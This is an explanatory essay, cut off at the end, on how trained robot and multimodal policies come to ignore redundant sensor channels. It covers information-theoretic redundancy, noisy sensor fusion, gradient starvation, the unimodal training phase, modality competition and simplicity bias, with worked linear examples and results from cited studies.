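# Agents that learn to ignore redundant inputs, and what that means for spoofing and oversight

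## What redundant inputs are and what it means to ignore one

A learned agent is a robot or program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Many such agents can observe the same fact in more than one way. A delivery vehicle can find its position by satellite or by matching camera images against a map, and a program that operates a web browser can use the picture on the screen or the page code behind it. Engineers often add a second source for safety, so that the agent still has one if the other fails. But an agent can learn to rely on one source and ignore the rest, which removes this benefit, and its behaviour won't show this while the sources agree.

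*Sensing Which Modality Matters* (Yang, Romeres and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot reaching into a shelf. It has a camera on its head and another on its right wrist, and both normally show the object it has to reach. When someone places the object deeper in the shelf, the board above it blocks the head camera's view. The wrist camera still shows the object, but the robot stops or moves erratically.

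Each camera here is a *channel*, a separate route by which information reaches the agent. (Joint-angle readings, page code and typed instructions are also channels; many papers call them "modalities".) The two cameras are normally *redundant* because either one shows where the object is. *Reliance* is how much the agent's output changes when one channel changes and the others stay fixed, and this robot evidently relied heavily on its head camera. The blocked view was an accident of placement, but an attacker could produce something similar on purpose through *single-channel spoofing*, for example by replacing the head camera's image with a doctored one that shows the object on the wrong shelf, while the wrist camera still shows its real location. The doctored image would mislead a robot that acts only on its head camera but would not affect one that acts only on its wrist camera.

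So redundancy is a property of the data and reliance is a property of the trained agent. The link between them is the training.

Training produces a *policy*, a mapping from observations to actions that is now usually a neural network. In *imitation learning*, a person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the network learns to output the actions the person took. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts by itself and receives a numerical reward after each action. *Playing Games in the Dark* (Silva, Vasco and colleagues, 2019) defines the best policy as the one that collects the most reward, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 setting how much later rewards count. Yang and colleagues used imitation learning to train a vision-language-action model (VLA), which builds on a pretrained image-and-text model and turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

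Older robots estimated where things were in a separate stage, and an engineer could set how much each sensor counted in it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the move towards end-to-end models, which learn to go directly from sensor input to action. In such a model, training rather than an engineer determines how much each of the two cameras counts, and the usual training score (error against the demonstrations, or reward) has no term for using both.

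### When a second channel adds nothing

Sensor engineers have long classified sources by how they relate to each other. *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* (Castanedo, 2013) describes Hugh Durrant-Whyte's scheme, in which two cameras are redundant where their views overlap and complementary where they cover different parts of a scene. This distinction is adequate for informal use, but it doesn't specify how much overlap is enough or for what purpose.

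A sharper definition starts from a fact F that matters for the task, such as which of two bins holds a toy. Suppose channel A is already known. How much uncertainty about F would channel B still remove? The answer, in bits, is the *conditional mutual information*

$$I(F;B\mid A)=H(F\mid A)-H(F\mid A,B),$$

where H is the uncertainty that remains given whatever stands after the bar. If the toy is equally likely to be in either bin, there is one bit of uncertainty to begin with. When both cameras show the bins, camera A removes the whole bit and camera B has nothing left to remove, so I(F;B|A) = 0. Duan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views*, built the contrary case with a real two-armed robot. Both of its wrist cameras faced the outer walls of the bins at the start and only the head camera showed the toy, so the head camera supplied the full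 bit. In the examples they show, a policy without the head camera went to the left bin both times, wherever the toy was.

If I(F;B|A) = 0, the best possible guess of F from A alone is exactly as good as the best guess from A and B together. A policy that ignores B can therefore do as well in training as one that uses both channels, and the training score favors neither. Which one the network learns depends on how training proceeds, which the next section covers.

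Redundancy need not be mutual. A blurred copy of an image is redundant given the sharp original, but not the other way round. Two channels can also be useless separately but sufficient together. If a red cup and a blue cup are placed on a table in random order and a robot is told to take a randomly chosen colour, neither the image nor the instruction alone predicts the correct side better than chance, but together they determine it. Researchers call this *synergy*. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) splits I(F;B|A) into the information unique to B and the synergy, so if I(F;B|A) is zero, both are zero. An instruction that a robot needs in order to choose between objects is therefore not redundant, even if it is of little use without the image.

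Whether an input is redundant also depends on the data used to measure redundancy. The shelf robot's cameras were redundant until the object moved back. In *Pixel* (2026), which presents a mobile two-armed robot, the effect of removing the head camera depended on how the demonstrations were collected. Policies trained on demonstrations from people wearing or carrying sensors made 82.0% average progress through their tasks with head and wrist cameras, 66.5% with only the wrist cameras and 39.9% with only the head camera. With demonstrations from remote control, removing the head camera lowered average progress much less, from 78.7% to 74.0%. This is probably because the people wearing or carrying sensors deliberately moved their heads to look at things, and a policy without the head camera could not reproduce those movements reliably.

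In imitation learning, the relevant fact is the action the demonstrator chose, so a channel the demonstrator never saw can be redundant almost by construction. In *Vision in Action* (2025), the person steering the robot saw only the view from its movable head camera, so the wrist camera images could add little to an explanation of that person's choices. Adding those images to the policy's input lowered success by 18.33% on average.

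That drop points to a limit of the definition. Zero conditional mutual information means that the *best possible* policy gains nothing from B, but B may still harm a particular network trained on a few hundred demonstrations. Duan and colleagues trained policies on three tabletop tasks with wide-angle wrist cameras, which already covered the objects, grippers and goals. The mean score was 70.4 out of 100 without a head camera and 64.7 with one. When they cropped the head image to the work area, the mean rose to about 79, so the head camera provided useful information that the policy had failed to extract from the full image. Some of that gain may be due to resolution, since the network sees a fixed number of pixels. Each task and camera set-up had only ten trials, and Duan and colleagues treat the differences as trends.

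### Two noisy sensors

Real sensors have errors, and a second noisy measurement nearly always adds a little. How much it adds is a standard calculation. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance, each with random error around the true value, and the errors are independent. The most precise weighted average gives each sensor a weight proportional to one over its error variance (the square of the standard deviation σ):

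$$w_A=\frac{1/\sigma_A^2}{1/\sigma_A^2+1/\sigma_B^2},\qquad \sigma_{AB}^2=\frac{\sigma_A^2\,\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}.$$

If the two sensors' errors have standard deviations of 1 cm and 3 cm, their variances are 1 and 9, the optimal weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined estimate has a variance of 0.9. An agent that combines both sensors optimally therefore has a typical error of 0.95 cm, while an agent that ignores the worse sensor has a typical error of 1 cm, about half a millimetre more. As long as neither sensor is faulty or spoofed, ignoring the worse one is nearly optimal.

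With two sensors of 1 cm each, the weights are equal, the variance halves to 0.5 cm², and the typical error falls to 0.71 cm. Halving the variance is the most that a second sensor can contribute, and it happens when the two are equally reliable, as *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* notes for human perception. An agent that ignores one of these sensors has a typical error of 1 cm instead of 0.71 cm. If nothing was known about the distance beforehand, the extra sensor adds 0.5 bits of information in the equal case and about 0.08 bits in the unequal one.

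*The Subjective Visual Vertical and the Subjective Haptic Vertical*, a study of how people judge the tilt of a rod by sight and touch, notes that optimal integration requires uncorrelated noise. Two cameras on one robot share lighting, glare and calibration errors, so their errors will often be correlated. For the 1 cm and 3 cm sensors, a correlation of one third reduces the ideal weight of the worse sensor to zero. In general, the weight reaches zero when the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. At that point the worse sensor is redundant in the strict sense, although its readings still vary with the true value.

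This makes neglect hard to detect from performance. Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, point out that when a person's two senses differ greatly in precision, the gain from combining them can be smaller than the measurement error. An experimenter then cannot tell whether the person combines them optimally or just follows the better one. The same problem arises when trying to infer from accuracy alone whether a robot uses its second camera.

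### Four conditions that look alike

"The agent ignores channel B" can describe several different situations, and they call for different repairs.

*Channel collapse* happens when training leaves an agent relying almost entirely on one of several redundant channels. Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, use "modality collapse" in much the same sense, for models that rely on a subset of their modalities and ignore the rest. *MiMIC* (2026) distinguishes collapse from the problem of coping with a missing channel, since collapse can hurt performance even when every channel is present.

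An agent may also be *unable to read* a channel. If the software shrinks the wrist image until the object covers two pixels, relying more on that image won't help the agent.

*Dominance under conflict* is the tendency to follow one channel when two disagree, even though the agent can read both. The weighted average above makes sense for small disagreements, but if one camera puts the object on the left of the shelf and the other on the right, the average is a spot in the middle where there is no object. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* limits the averaging rule for sight and sound to gaps of less than 10 degrees, and suggests that beyond this people may instead infer whether the two signals have a common cause. Choosing one channel is often right, but always choosing the same one is a problem, because the agent will follow it even when it is false.

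*Entanglement* is the opposite of collapse, a failure in which the agent depends on channels it does not need, and disturbing any of them breaks it. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that drives well with all its sensors working but cannot drive at all once one fails. Yang and colleagues measured something close to this in simulation. On navigation tasks, where the head camera had the useful view and the wrist cameras did not, their standard policy succeeded 42.3% of the time. Placing black patches over the wrist images alone cut that to 15.5%.

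When an agent needs a fact that both A and B show, the four conditions in their pure forms would produce the following test results.

| Condition | Hide A | Hide B | Make A and B disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse onto A | Fails | No change | Follows A |
| Unable to read B | Fails | No change | Follows A |
| A dominates under conflict | Works from B | Works from A | Follows A |
| Entanglement | Fails | Fails | Unpredictable, often fails |

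A conflict test alone cannot distinguish the first three rows. Collapse and inability to read B match in every column, so telling them apart requires inspecting the network's internals or doing some retraining. The shelf robot shows why one observation is not enough to classify a failure. Yang and colleagues class its failure as entanglement because the policy could not fall back on the one camera that still worked, but a policy that had collapsed onto the head camera would also have stopped. To tell which happened, one would have to cover only the wrist camera.

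The literature does not use terms consistently. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat, 2026) uses "strong-modality collapse" for damage to the *dominant* channel. In one of the paper's models, the accuracy of the text pathway fell from 74.9% to 56.4% after it was combined with other inputs. Some robotics papers use "modality collapse" in a sense unrelated to inputs, for a policy that produces only one of several possible behaviours.

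### Where the channels meet

*Fusion* is the combining of channels inside a model, and where it happens affects which of these conditions can arise and how visible they are. *Multimodal Fusion and Vision-Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three types. Early fusion joins the raw data before the model extracts any features, for instance by stacking a colour image and a depth map into one input. Intermediate fusion extracts features from each channel separately, then joins or weights them. Late fusion produces a complete decision from each channel and combines only the decisions. A robot picking up a mug, for example, might estimate the mug's position from each camera separately and then merge the estimates by a rule. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the separate outputs of late fusion can still be used independently, but that the merging step has only the information those outputs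 retain. It also notes that fusion at any stage cannot recover information an encoder has already lost.

With late fusion, an engineer can read the wrist camera's estimate and see how much weight it gets. Early fusion doesn't allow this check, because the network may never form an estimate from the wrist camera alone. Yang and colleagues say that VLAs typically use early fusion, and they argue that it encourages a network to learn accidental correlations between channels, especially because robot demonstrations are few and similar to one another.

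## How training settles on one input and drops its duplicate

The training score doesn't favor using two redundant cameras over using one, so a network that ends up relying on one must do so because of how training proceeds.

Nearly all neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. At each step, the training program compares the network's output with the correct one, calculates how a small change in each weight (an adjustable number in the network) would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. All the weights respond to the same error, so if the weights attached to camera A grow faster and remove it, the weights attached to camera B stop changing.

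### When the error runs out

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, studied this effect in classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the network's output times the correct label. A large positive m means that the network is confidently right. The gradient for every weight contains the factor

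$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At the start of training, m is about 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once camera A alone has raised m to 5, the factor is 0.0067. This causes *gradient starvation*, in which camera B's weights get a signal about 75 times weaker from that example, however informative camera B's image is.

A small change in the data can make a network stop using an input. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. At first no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and a different architecture all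 failed to restore the curve. A penalty on large outputs, which stops m from growing so far that the error signal disappears, did restore it. This is fairly direct evidence that the vanishing error signal caused the network to ignore the vertical coordinate.

Formally, feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger in the data lowers the network's response to feature 2 at the end of training. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and their learning is slightly coupled. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network that behaves as a linear function of its weights. It uses "feature" to mean a direction in the network's internal space. One camera can supply many such features, and one feature can draw on both cameras, so the theorem applies to channels only to the extent that each feature draws on a single channel. Starvation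 can be useful if the dominant feature stays equally reliable after training, because ignoring the weaker features prevents some overfitting.

Psychologists met the same pattern in animals long before. In *blocking*, an experimenter pairs a light with food until the animal expects food whenever the light comes on, then presents the light and a tone together, again with food. The animal learns little about the tone. In *overshadowing*, the two cues appear together from the start, and the weaker one acquires less influence than it would have acquired alone. The Rescorla–Wagner rule accounts for both. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a simulator for such models, give it in essentially this form:

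$$\Delta V_x=\alpha_x\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda-\sum_i V_i\Big).$$

Here V is how strongly a cue predicts the outcome, λ is the maximum prediction strength the outcome can support, and α and β are the salience of the cue and of the outcome. The sum runs over all the cues present, which was the rule's main innovation. If the light already fully predicts the food, the bracket is zero and the tone gains nothing. *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) reproduced blocking and overshadowing in a simulated network of neurons that learn by correcting their own prediction errors.

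### Two channels that carry the same number

The shared error explains why learning stops, but how unevenly the agent ends up relying on the two inputs depends on the architecture. An example small enough to solve by hand shows how much the architecture matters.

Let the target be a number s that varies from example to example with mean 0 and variance 1. Channel A delivers s and channel B delivers 0.5s. B is a half-volume copy, so either channel alone determines s exactly. A one-layer linear model multiplies each channel by a weight and adds the results:

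$$\hat y=w_A\,s+w_B\,(0.5\,s).$$

The fraction of s that the model still gets wrong is e = 1 − w_A − 0.5w_B, and the loss is half the mean squared error, e²/2. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{dw_A}{dt}=e,\qquad \frac{dw_B}{dt}=0.5\,e.$$

B's weight changes half as fast as A's because its signal is half as large. If both weights start at zero, w_B is always half of w_A, and both stop changing when e reaches zero, at w_A = 0.8 and w_B = 0.4. A then contributes 80% of the output and B contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so A overshadows B, but both channels still affect the output.

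Infinitely many other pairs of weights would have fitted the data perfectly, including (1, 0) and (0, 2). Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) note in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* that gradient descent on a one-layer linear model ends at the perfect solution nearest to where it started. The point (0.8, 0.4) is 0.89 from the origin, while (1, 0) is 1 away.

Now give each channel its own two-layer branch, and add the branches at the end:

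$$\hat y=a_1a_2\,s+b_1b_2\,(0.5\,s).$$

The model can represent exactly the same functions as before. Suppose that all four weights start at 0.01, so each branch has an overall weight (w_A = a₁a₂ and w_B = b₁b₂) of 0.0001. The gradient for a₁ now contains a₂ as a factor and vice versa, because changing one layer has little effect while the other layer is nearly zero. Working this through for the overall weights gives

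$$\frac{dw_A}{dt}=2e\,w_A,\qquad \frac{dw_B}{dt}=e\,w_B.$$

Each weight grows in proportion to its current size, and A's percentage growth rate is twice B's. A's lead therefore widens exponentially as long as there is error to correct.

| Time | Share of s supplied by A | Share supplied by B | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.04% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 0.24% | 76.9% |
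| 6 | 93.7% | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 99.4% | 0.50% | 0.1% |

The end point follows without tracking time. Since A's growth rate is always double B's, A's growth factor is always the square of B's:

$$\frac{w_A}{0.0001}=\left(\frac{w_B}{0.0001}\right)^{2}.$$

When A has grown about 10,000-fold, to nearly 1, B has grown only about 100-fold, to 0.01. Half of that is 0.005, so the split ends near 99.5% and 0.5%. This is channel collapse, and it happens without any change in the data or the loss.

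The collapse was this severe because the starting weights were small and B's signal was the weaker one. With overall starting weights of 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴, B's share would fall to about 0.005%. If B delivered 0.9s, the same branches would end near 73% and 27%, compared with 55% and 45% for the one-layer model, and if B delivered s, their shares would be equal. Strength here is only a matter of scale, so an engineer who doubled the B signal before training would remove the collapse without adding any information.

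Yun and colleagues proved a general version for networks in which every input has its own chain of weights. The solution depends on the size of the starting weights. When they are large, training approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, or a weighted version of that sum if the starting weights are unequal. As the starting weights of two-layer chains shrink to zero, training approaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example, that sum is 1 for the pair (1, 0) and 1.2 for (0.8, 0.4), so the favored solution uses A alone. Yun and colleagues also trained small networks that began as the same function but with different starting scales, and these followed different paths to end points that matched the theory.

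Those results are for regression. In classification with cross-entropy, the weights never stop growing, because a more confident correct answer always lowers the loss a little, and the starting scale stops mattering in the limit. Under some conditions on how training converges, the two-layer version tends towards the sparse solution from any starting scale.

It would be a mistake to read the 80/20 model as the safe one. If channel A goes silent, that model outputs 0.2s, which is badly wrong, although channel B still shows s perfectly. If B goes silent, it outputs 0.8s. Both channels influence the output, but neither can replace the other, because training never presented a case in which one was missing. (Hiding channels at random during training, called channel dropout, supplies such cases.)

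### How long the one-channel phase lasts

Most real channels overlap only partly. Yedi Zhang, Peter Latham and Andrew Saxe developed a theory of linear networks that covers partial overlap. It also gives the length of the *unimodal phase*, the part of training when the network has learned to use only one channel.

Take two-layer branches again, with inputs x_A and x_B, a target y and a remaining error e = y − ŷ. The weights in B's branch change according to

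$$\frac{db_1}{dt}=b_2\,\mathrm{E}[x_B e],\qquad \frac{db_2}{dt}=b_1\,\mathrm{E}[x_B e],$$

where E is the average over the data. If b₁ and b₂ are both zero, neither changes, however large the error. So a network that makes the best possible prediction from A, and has nothing in B's branch, is at a point where every gradient vanishes. If B could still reduce the error, this point is a *saddle*: the loss is flat there, but slopes downward in the direction that enlarges B's weights. There is a matching saddle at which the network has learned only B, and another where it has learned nothing.

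Training starts with small but nonzero weights, so it passes near a saddle point without stopping. The loss drops as the network learns A, plateaus while B's tiny weights compound, then drops again. Someone watching the loss could easily mistake the plateau for the end of training.

How long is the plateau? Let S_A and S_B be the covariances of the two channels with the target, and suppose that S_A is larger and both are positive. At first each branch compounds at a rate set by its own covariance, so A finishes first, at time t_A. By then B has completed a fraction S_B/S_A of its growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. It must complete the rest at a new rate, because A has removed part of the error that B was responding to. The new rate is

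$$R=S_B-S_A\,\frac{C}{V_A},$$

where C is the covariance between the channels and V_A is the variance of A. R is the covariance between B and whatever A has left unexplained. When R is positive, the ratio of the two learning times is

$$\frac{t_B}{t_A}=1+\frac{S_A-S_B}{R}.$$

Suppose the target is the sum of the two channels, A with variance 1 and B with variance 0.5. If the channels are uncorrelated, learning B takes twice as long as learning A. With a correlation of 0.9 it takes 6.3 times as long, and with a correlation of 0.99 about 51 times. B contributes the same amount to the target in all three cases, but at higher correlations the network can already reproduce more of B from A.

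When B is fully redundant, R is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the network never goes back to learn B. This applies to exact copies, like the half-volume channel above, and to degraded ones. If B is A plus random noise and the target depends only on A, then B is correlated with the target but not with the remaining error. For normally distributed channels, R is zero exactly when the conditional mutual information I(y;B|A) is zero, so the network never learns B exactly when B meets the strict definition of redundancy.

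The formula assumes starting weights so small that B is still negligible when A finishes. This assumption fails when the channels are close in strength. The channel delivering 0.9s is fully redundant, and by the formula the network should never learn it. Yet it ends with 27% of the output, because it grew mostly while there was still error left to correct. Predicting collapse therefore requires knowing the starting weights as well as the correlation between the sensors.

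### Where the channels join

In these examples the branches meet only at the output. Merging them earlier shortens the unimodal phase. Suppose a three-layer network has two uncorrelated channels, A and B, whose covariances with the target are 1 and 0.5, and every weight starts at 0.01. If each channel has its own three layers, the network learns A after about 100 units of time and B after about 200. If the channels share the last layer, the times are about 92 and 97. Learning A has already enlarged the shared weight that B's signal passes through, so B's private layers catch up quickly.

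With early fusion, the channels share everything after the first set of weights. Consider a single hidden unit that adds w_A x_A and w_B x_B and passes the sum on through a weight u. The two input weights then change according to

$$\frac{dw_A}{dt}=u\,\mathrm{E}[x_A e],\qquad \frac{dw_B}{dt}=u\,\mathrm{E}[x_B e].$$

B's growth no longer depends on B's own weight. Both equations contain the same factor u, so once learning from A enlarges u, B's weight grows faster too, and there is no saddle at which the network has learned only one channel. In the example with s and 0.5s, the result is again close to 80% and 20%. Yun and colleagues proved more generally that a deep, fully connected linear network approaches the fit with the smallest sum of *squared* weights as its starting weights shrink to zero. Tiny starting weights, which produce collapse in separate branches, therefore produce sharing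 here.

This helps to explain how the same kind of training can lead to opposite failures. Late fusion tends towards collapse. Early fusion tends towards a mixture in which disturbing either channel spoils the output, which fits Yang and colleagues' argument that it encourages accidental correlations between a robot's cameras. But the finding that early fusion protects against collapse comes from linear networks. The network that Pezeshki and colleagues trained on the two crescents used early fusion, since its first layer received both coordinates, and it still ignored one of them.

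Other parts of the theory hold up better outside the linear case. The saddle in late fusion comes from multiplying one layer by another. If a branch uses rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive inputs and block negative ones), each layer's gradient still contains the other layer as a factor, so the gradient is still zero when all the branch's weights are zero. The exact time ratio is less likely to hold because it requires covariances alone to describe what each channel can contribute, which is true of a linear network but not of one reading camera images.

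### How a temporary phase becomes permanent

The network learns a partly redundant channel late in training if it has plenty of data. With little data, it may never learn that channel, because it can memorise the training examples through the other one first.

A linear model with at least as many independent inputs as training examples can fit every example exactly, including the random errors in the labels. Suppose there are 200 examples, the head camera supplies several thousand numbers per image, and the model reaches an exact fit using the head camera while the wrist camera's weights are still close to zero. The error e is then zero on every training example, so the training average E[x_B e] is also zero, the wrist camera's weights stop changing, and the saddle has become a minimum. The details memorised from the head camera are useless on new images, where the wrist camera would help,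 but no training error remains from which the network could learn to use it.

The network may therefore overfit A before it learns B, and anything that lengthens the unimodal phase (later fusion, higher correlation, a larger difference in strength) makes this more likely. The usual precaution, stopping training when the error on held-out data begins to rise, may not help because it could end training during the plateau, before the network has learned B at all. Robot policies seem vulnerable to this problem, since they often learn from only a few hundred demonstrations with high-resolution images.

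### When chance picks the winner

In the examples so far, training has always settled on the stronger channel. But Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that in a nonlinear network, which channel training settles on can depend on the network's random initial weights.

The analysis is of a classifier with K classes and two input channels. Each channel has its own one-layer encoder, and the network adds the encoders' outputs (late fusion). Either channel is enough to identify the class on most examples, but each is insufficient on a small share of them. The encoders use a smoothed ReLU, in which a weak signal x produces an output proportional to x^q, where q is at least 3.

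In the two-layer branches above, each weight grew at a rate proportional to its size, so two equally strong channels kept the ratio they started with. Here the rate is proportional to the weight's (q − 1)th power. If q = 3 and two equally strong channels start with weights of 0.011 and 0.010, the second weight has reached only about 0.1 when the first reaches 1, so their ratio has grown from 1.1 to about 10.

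Huang and colleagues divide training into two phases. In the first, for each class, the channel with the better combination of data strength and random starting weights grows until its neurons respond strongly. In the second, the loss falls quickly. The other channel stays near its starting level until training has almost converged. A stronger channel is more likely to win, but even a much weaker one has a non-vanishing probability of winning. Two robots with the same design and the same demonstrations could therefore end up relying on different cameras.

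The channels compete separately for each class. A network might recognise mugs by the head camera and plates by the wrist camera, and a single overall figure for its reliance on each camera would hide these two complete collapses. The theorem guarantees that the losing channel's encoder, tested alone, has an error rate of at least 1/K, which is the rate for an encoder that fails completely on one class and gets the others right. Huang and colleagues describe this as almost random guessing, but random guessing among K classes gives a far higher error rate of 1 − 1/K.

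A network that settles on one channel makes errors on examples where that channel is insufficient. In the theory, the joint network's test error is roughly an average of the two channels' insufficiency rates, weighted by how likely the network is to settle on each. If channel A is insufficient on 1% of examples and the network settles on it 70% of the time, and B is insufficient on 5%, the joint network has an error rate of about 2.2%, compared with 1% for a network trained only on A. Similarly, when Huang and colleagues classified items from images and text, the text-only network did better than the combined one. They also froze the image encoder after joint training and tested it alone. Its accuracy was zero on some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", although a network trained only on images had classified some of them correctly.

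### Collapse through shared neurons

In the accounts above, the network can drop a channel that has no noise. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which noise is essential and the damage occurs in the *fusion head*, the part of the network that combines the encoded channels.

One explanation starts with *polysemanticity*, the tendency of a single neuron to respond to several unrelated features. Suppose a neuron in the fusion head responds to a useful feature from the head camera (the edge of a mug) and a useless one from the wrist camera (flicker from a lamp). Changing the neuron's outgoing weight strengthens or weakens both features together. Training keeps the neuron because the mug's edge is useful, so the flicker also enters the combined signal. The flicker masks any useful information from the wrist camera, and that information no longer reduces the loss. The agent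 then learns to ignore the wrist camera, although the camera's encoder may have provided useful information.

Why would a network share neurons this way, when it could give the flicker a neuron of its own and suppress it? Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of gradient descent to change weights along only a few independent directions. With few directions available, features from different channels have to share them. (This is one form of *simplicity bias*, the preference of neural networks for simple solutions.)

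They also derive a lower bound on how often features from different channels collide in one neuron, and describe it as growing with the square of the number of channels m. The formula is

$$m(m-1)\,\frac{d_{\min}^2}{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2},$$

where d_i is the size of channel i's encoding and d_min is the smallest of these sizes. If all the encodings have the same size, this simplifies to (m − 1)/m, which is 1/2 for two channels, 2/3 for three and 9/10 for ten. So collisions do become more common as channels are added, but the bound levels off, and it is already substantial for a robot with two cameras.

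Chaudhuri and colleagues drew their evidence from MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. They compared the encoder of the channel that the combined model dropped with an identical encoder that also received its own training signal. The encoder trained only through the fusion head kept less usable information, and the gap widened as they added channels. This result fits their account and gradient starvation equally well, since an encoder that learns only through a shared error will also learn less once other channels have removed that error.

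Two further tests gave results that a shortage of error alone would not obviously predict. In the first, the researchers forced the model to give the dropped channel more weight. At about four times the normal weight, the number of independent directions in the combined representation fell sharply, to below that of a model trained on one channel. This sharp drop did not occur after they had trained the weak channel's encoder to resemble the strong channel's, which, according to their theory, frees directions for separating out the noise. In the second test, they added random noise to the weakest channel during training. Existing models did notably worse as the noise increased, while models with the modified encoders were less affected.

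The two main theorems explain why neurons become shared and how the modified encoders prevent it. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that both theorems depend on a restrictive condition, that every feature carries the same amount of unique information about the answer. Cameras, joint-angle readings and typed instructions are unlikely to satisfy that condition.

### What each account assumes

In all of the accounts, collapse comes from training channels together on one shared loss, and it can happen even when the lost channel is informative. The accounts differ in which networks they cover and in what determines which channel is lost.

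| Account | Network | Relation between the channels | Which channel loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient starvation (Pezeshki and colleagues) | Very wide, treated as linear in its weights; cross-entropy | Two coupled features of unequal strength | The weaker |
| Unimodal phase | Linear, with separate branches and small starting weights; squared error | Any overlap, up to full redundancy | The one with the smaller covariance with the target |
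| Modality competition (Huang and colleagues) | One-layer nonlinear encoders, added together; cross-entropy | Each usually sufficient, but not always | Depends on strength and on the random start |
| Shared neurons (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | Any encoders and fusion head, with updates in few directions | Equal unique information in each feature, plus noise | The one whose noise shares neurons with another channel's useful features |

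The mechanisms rest on different assumptions, so more than one could operate in the same robot, and an experimenter could tell some of them apart. If retraining with new random starting weights changes which camera the robot relies on, competition is a likely cause. If cleaning up the wrist image makes the robot use the wrist camera again, shared neurons are a better explanation than starvation. If the robot ignores a noiseless copy of its head camera feed at half strength, noise can't be the reason.

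None of these theories fully describes a modern robot policy. They cover supervised learning, which includes imitation learning but not reinforcement learning, where the agent's own actions determine what data it sees next. Most also assume that training starts from small random weights. In a VLA, the two cameras often share a pretrained encoder, so their weights don't start near zero. The weights for a joint-angle reading that enters through a new layer may well start there. Huang and colleagues leave pretrained encoders out of their analysis and suggest that pretraining helps because it extracts good features from every channel before the competition begins. But the policy may still not use those features, because the layers that turn them into movements learn from a single shared error.

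## Which input wins, and when several are kept

In the linear examples, the channel with the stronger signal won, and an engineer could have changed the winner by amplifying the other one. Real inputs also differ in how much computation it takes to decode them. A single joint reading shows whether a robot's gripper is closed, but learning the same thing from a camera requires interpreting thousands of pixels. When both inputs predict the answer equally well, networks usually learn to rely on the one that is easier to decode, which may be why some robots follow joint readings and neglect their cameras.

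### One easy input against many hard ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known demonstration. Each image combined a handwritten digit from MNIST with a small photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of animals and vehicles. Every image in one class showed a zero and a car, and every image in the other showed a one and a truck. Telling a zero from a one is much easier than telling a car from a truck.

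Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy and used only the digit. The photographs were also informative, since one of the four, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% on them alone.

To find out which half a network used, Shah and colleagues randomised one half of each test image by replacing it with the same half of another image, chosen at random. The new half looks normal but carries no information about the class. If a network relies only on the digit, randomising the digits should cut its accuracy to 50%, and randomising the photographs should change nothing. They also compared the network's numerical scores, because a network that used the photograph a little might still answer correctly, but with less confidence, when the photograph contradicted the digit. Randomising the photographs left the scores essentially the same.

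The digits predicted the class slightly better than the photographs did. Shah and colleagues removed this difference with artificial data, in which each example is a list of numbers and any one of them is enough to identify the class. They defined a number's complexity by how many linear pieces the decision boundary needs. A "linear" number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separates them. A "5-slab" number alternates between the classes over five ranges, so it needs four thresholds. Given one linear number and 249 5-slab numbers, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear one. Randomising the other 249 together had no effect on how well the network separated the classes. When the researchers removed the linear number from data of this kind, networks learned to use the slab numbers from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

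Adding more redundant inputs doesn't help if one of them is much easier to learn than the rest. The same input won in every architecture that Shah and colleagues tried. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the random starting weights can decide which input wins, but its inputs differ in strength rather than complexity.

Shah and colleagues also proved the result for a simple case, a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, of which one is linear, one is a 3-slab and the rest are noise. After training, the weights on the linear input are roughly √d times larger than those on the slab, which have barely moved from their starting values. This holds even if the classes are much closer together on the linear input.

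Networks can sometimes avoid this neglect. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digits and photographs, and reports that treating the top-ranked spectral components as the most important features makes it possible to find networks that use the photographs. The bias also appears outside image networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work on transformers, the architecture behind most VLAs, in which the bias was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets that transformers failed to learn from.

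### Availability against predictive power

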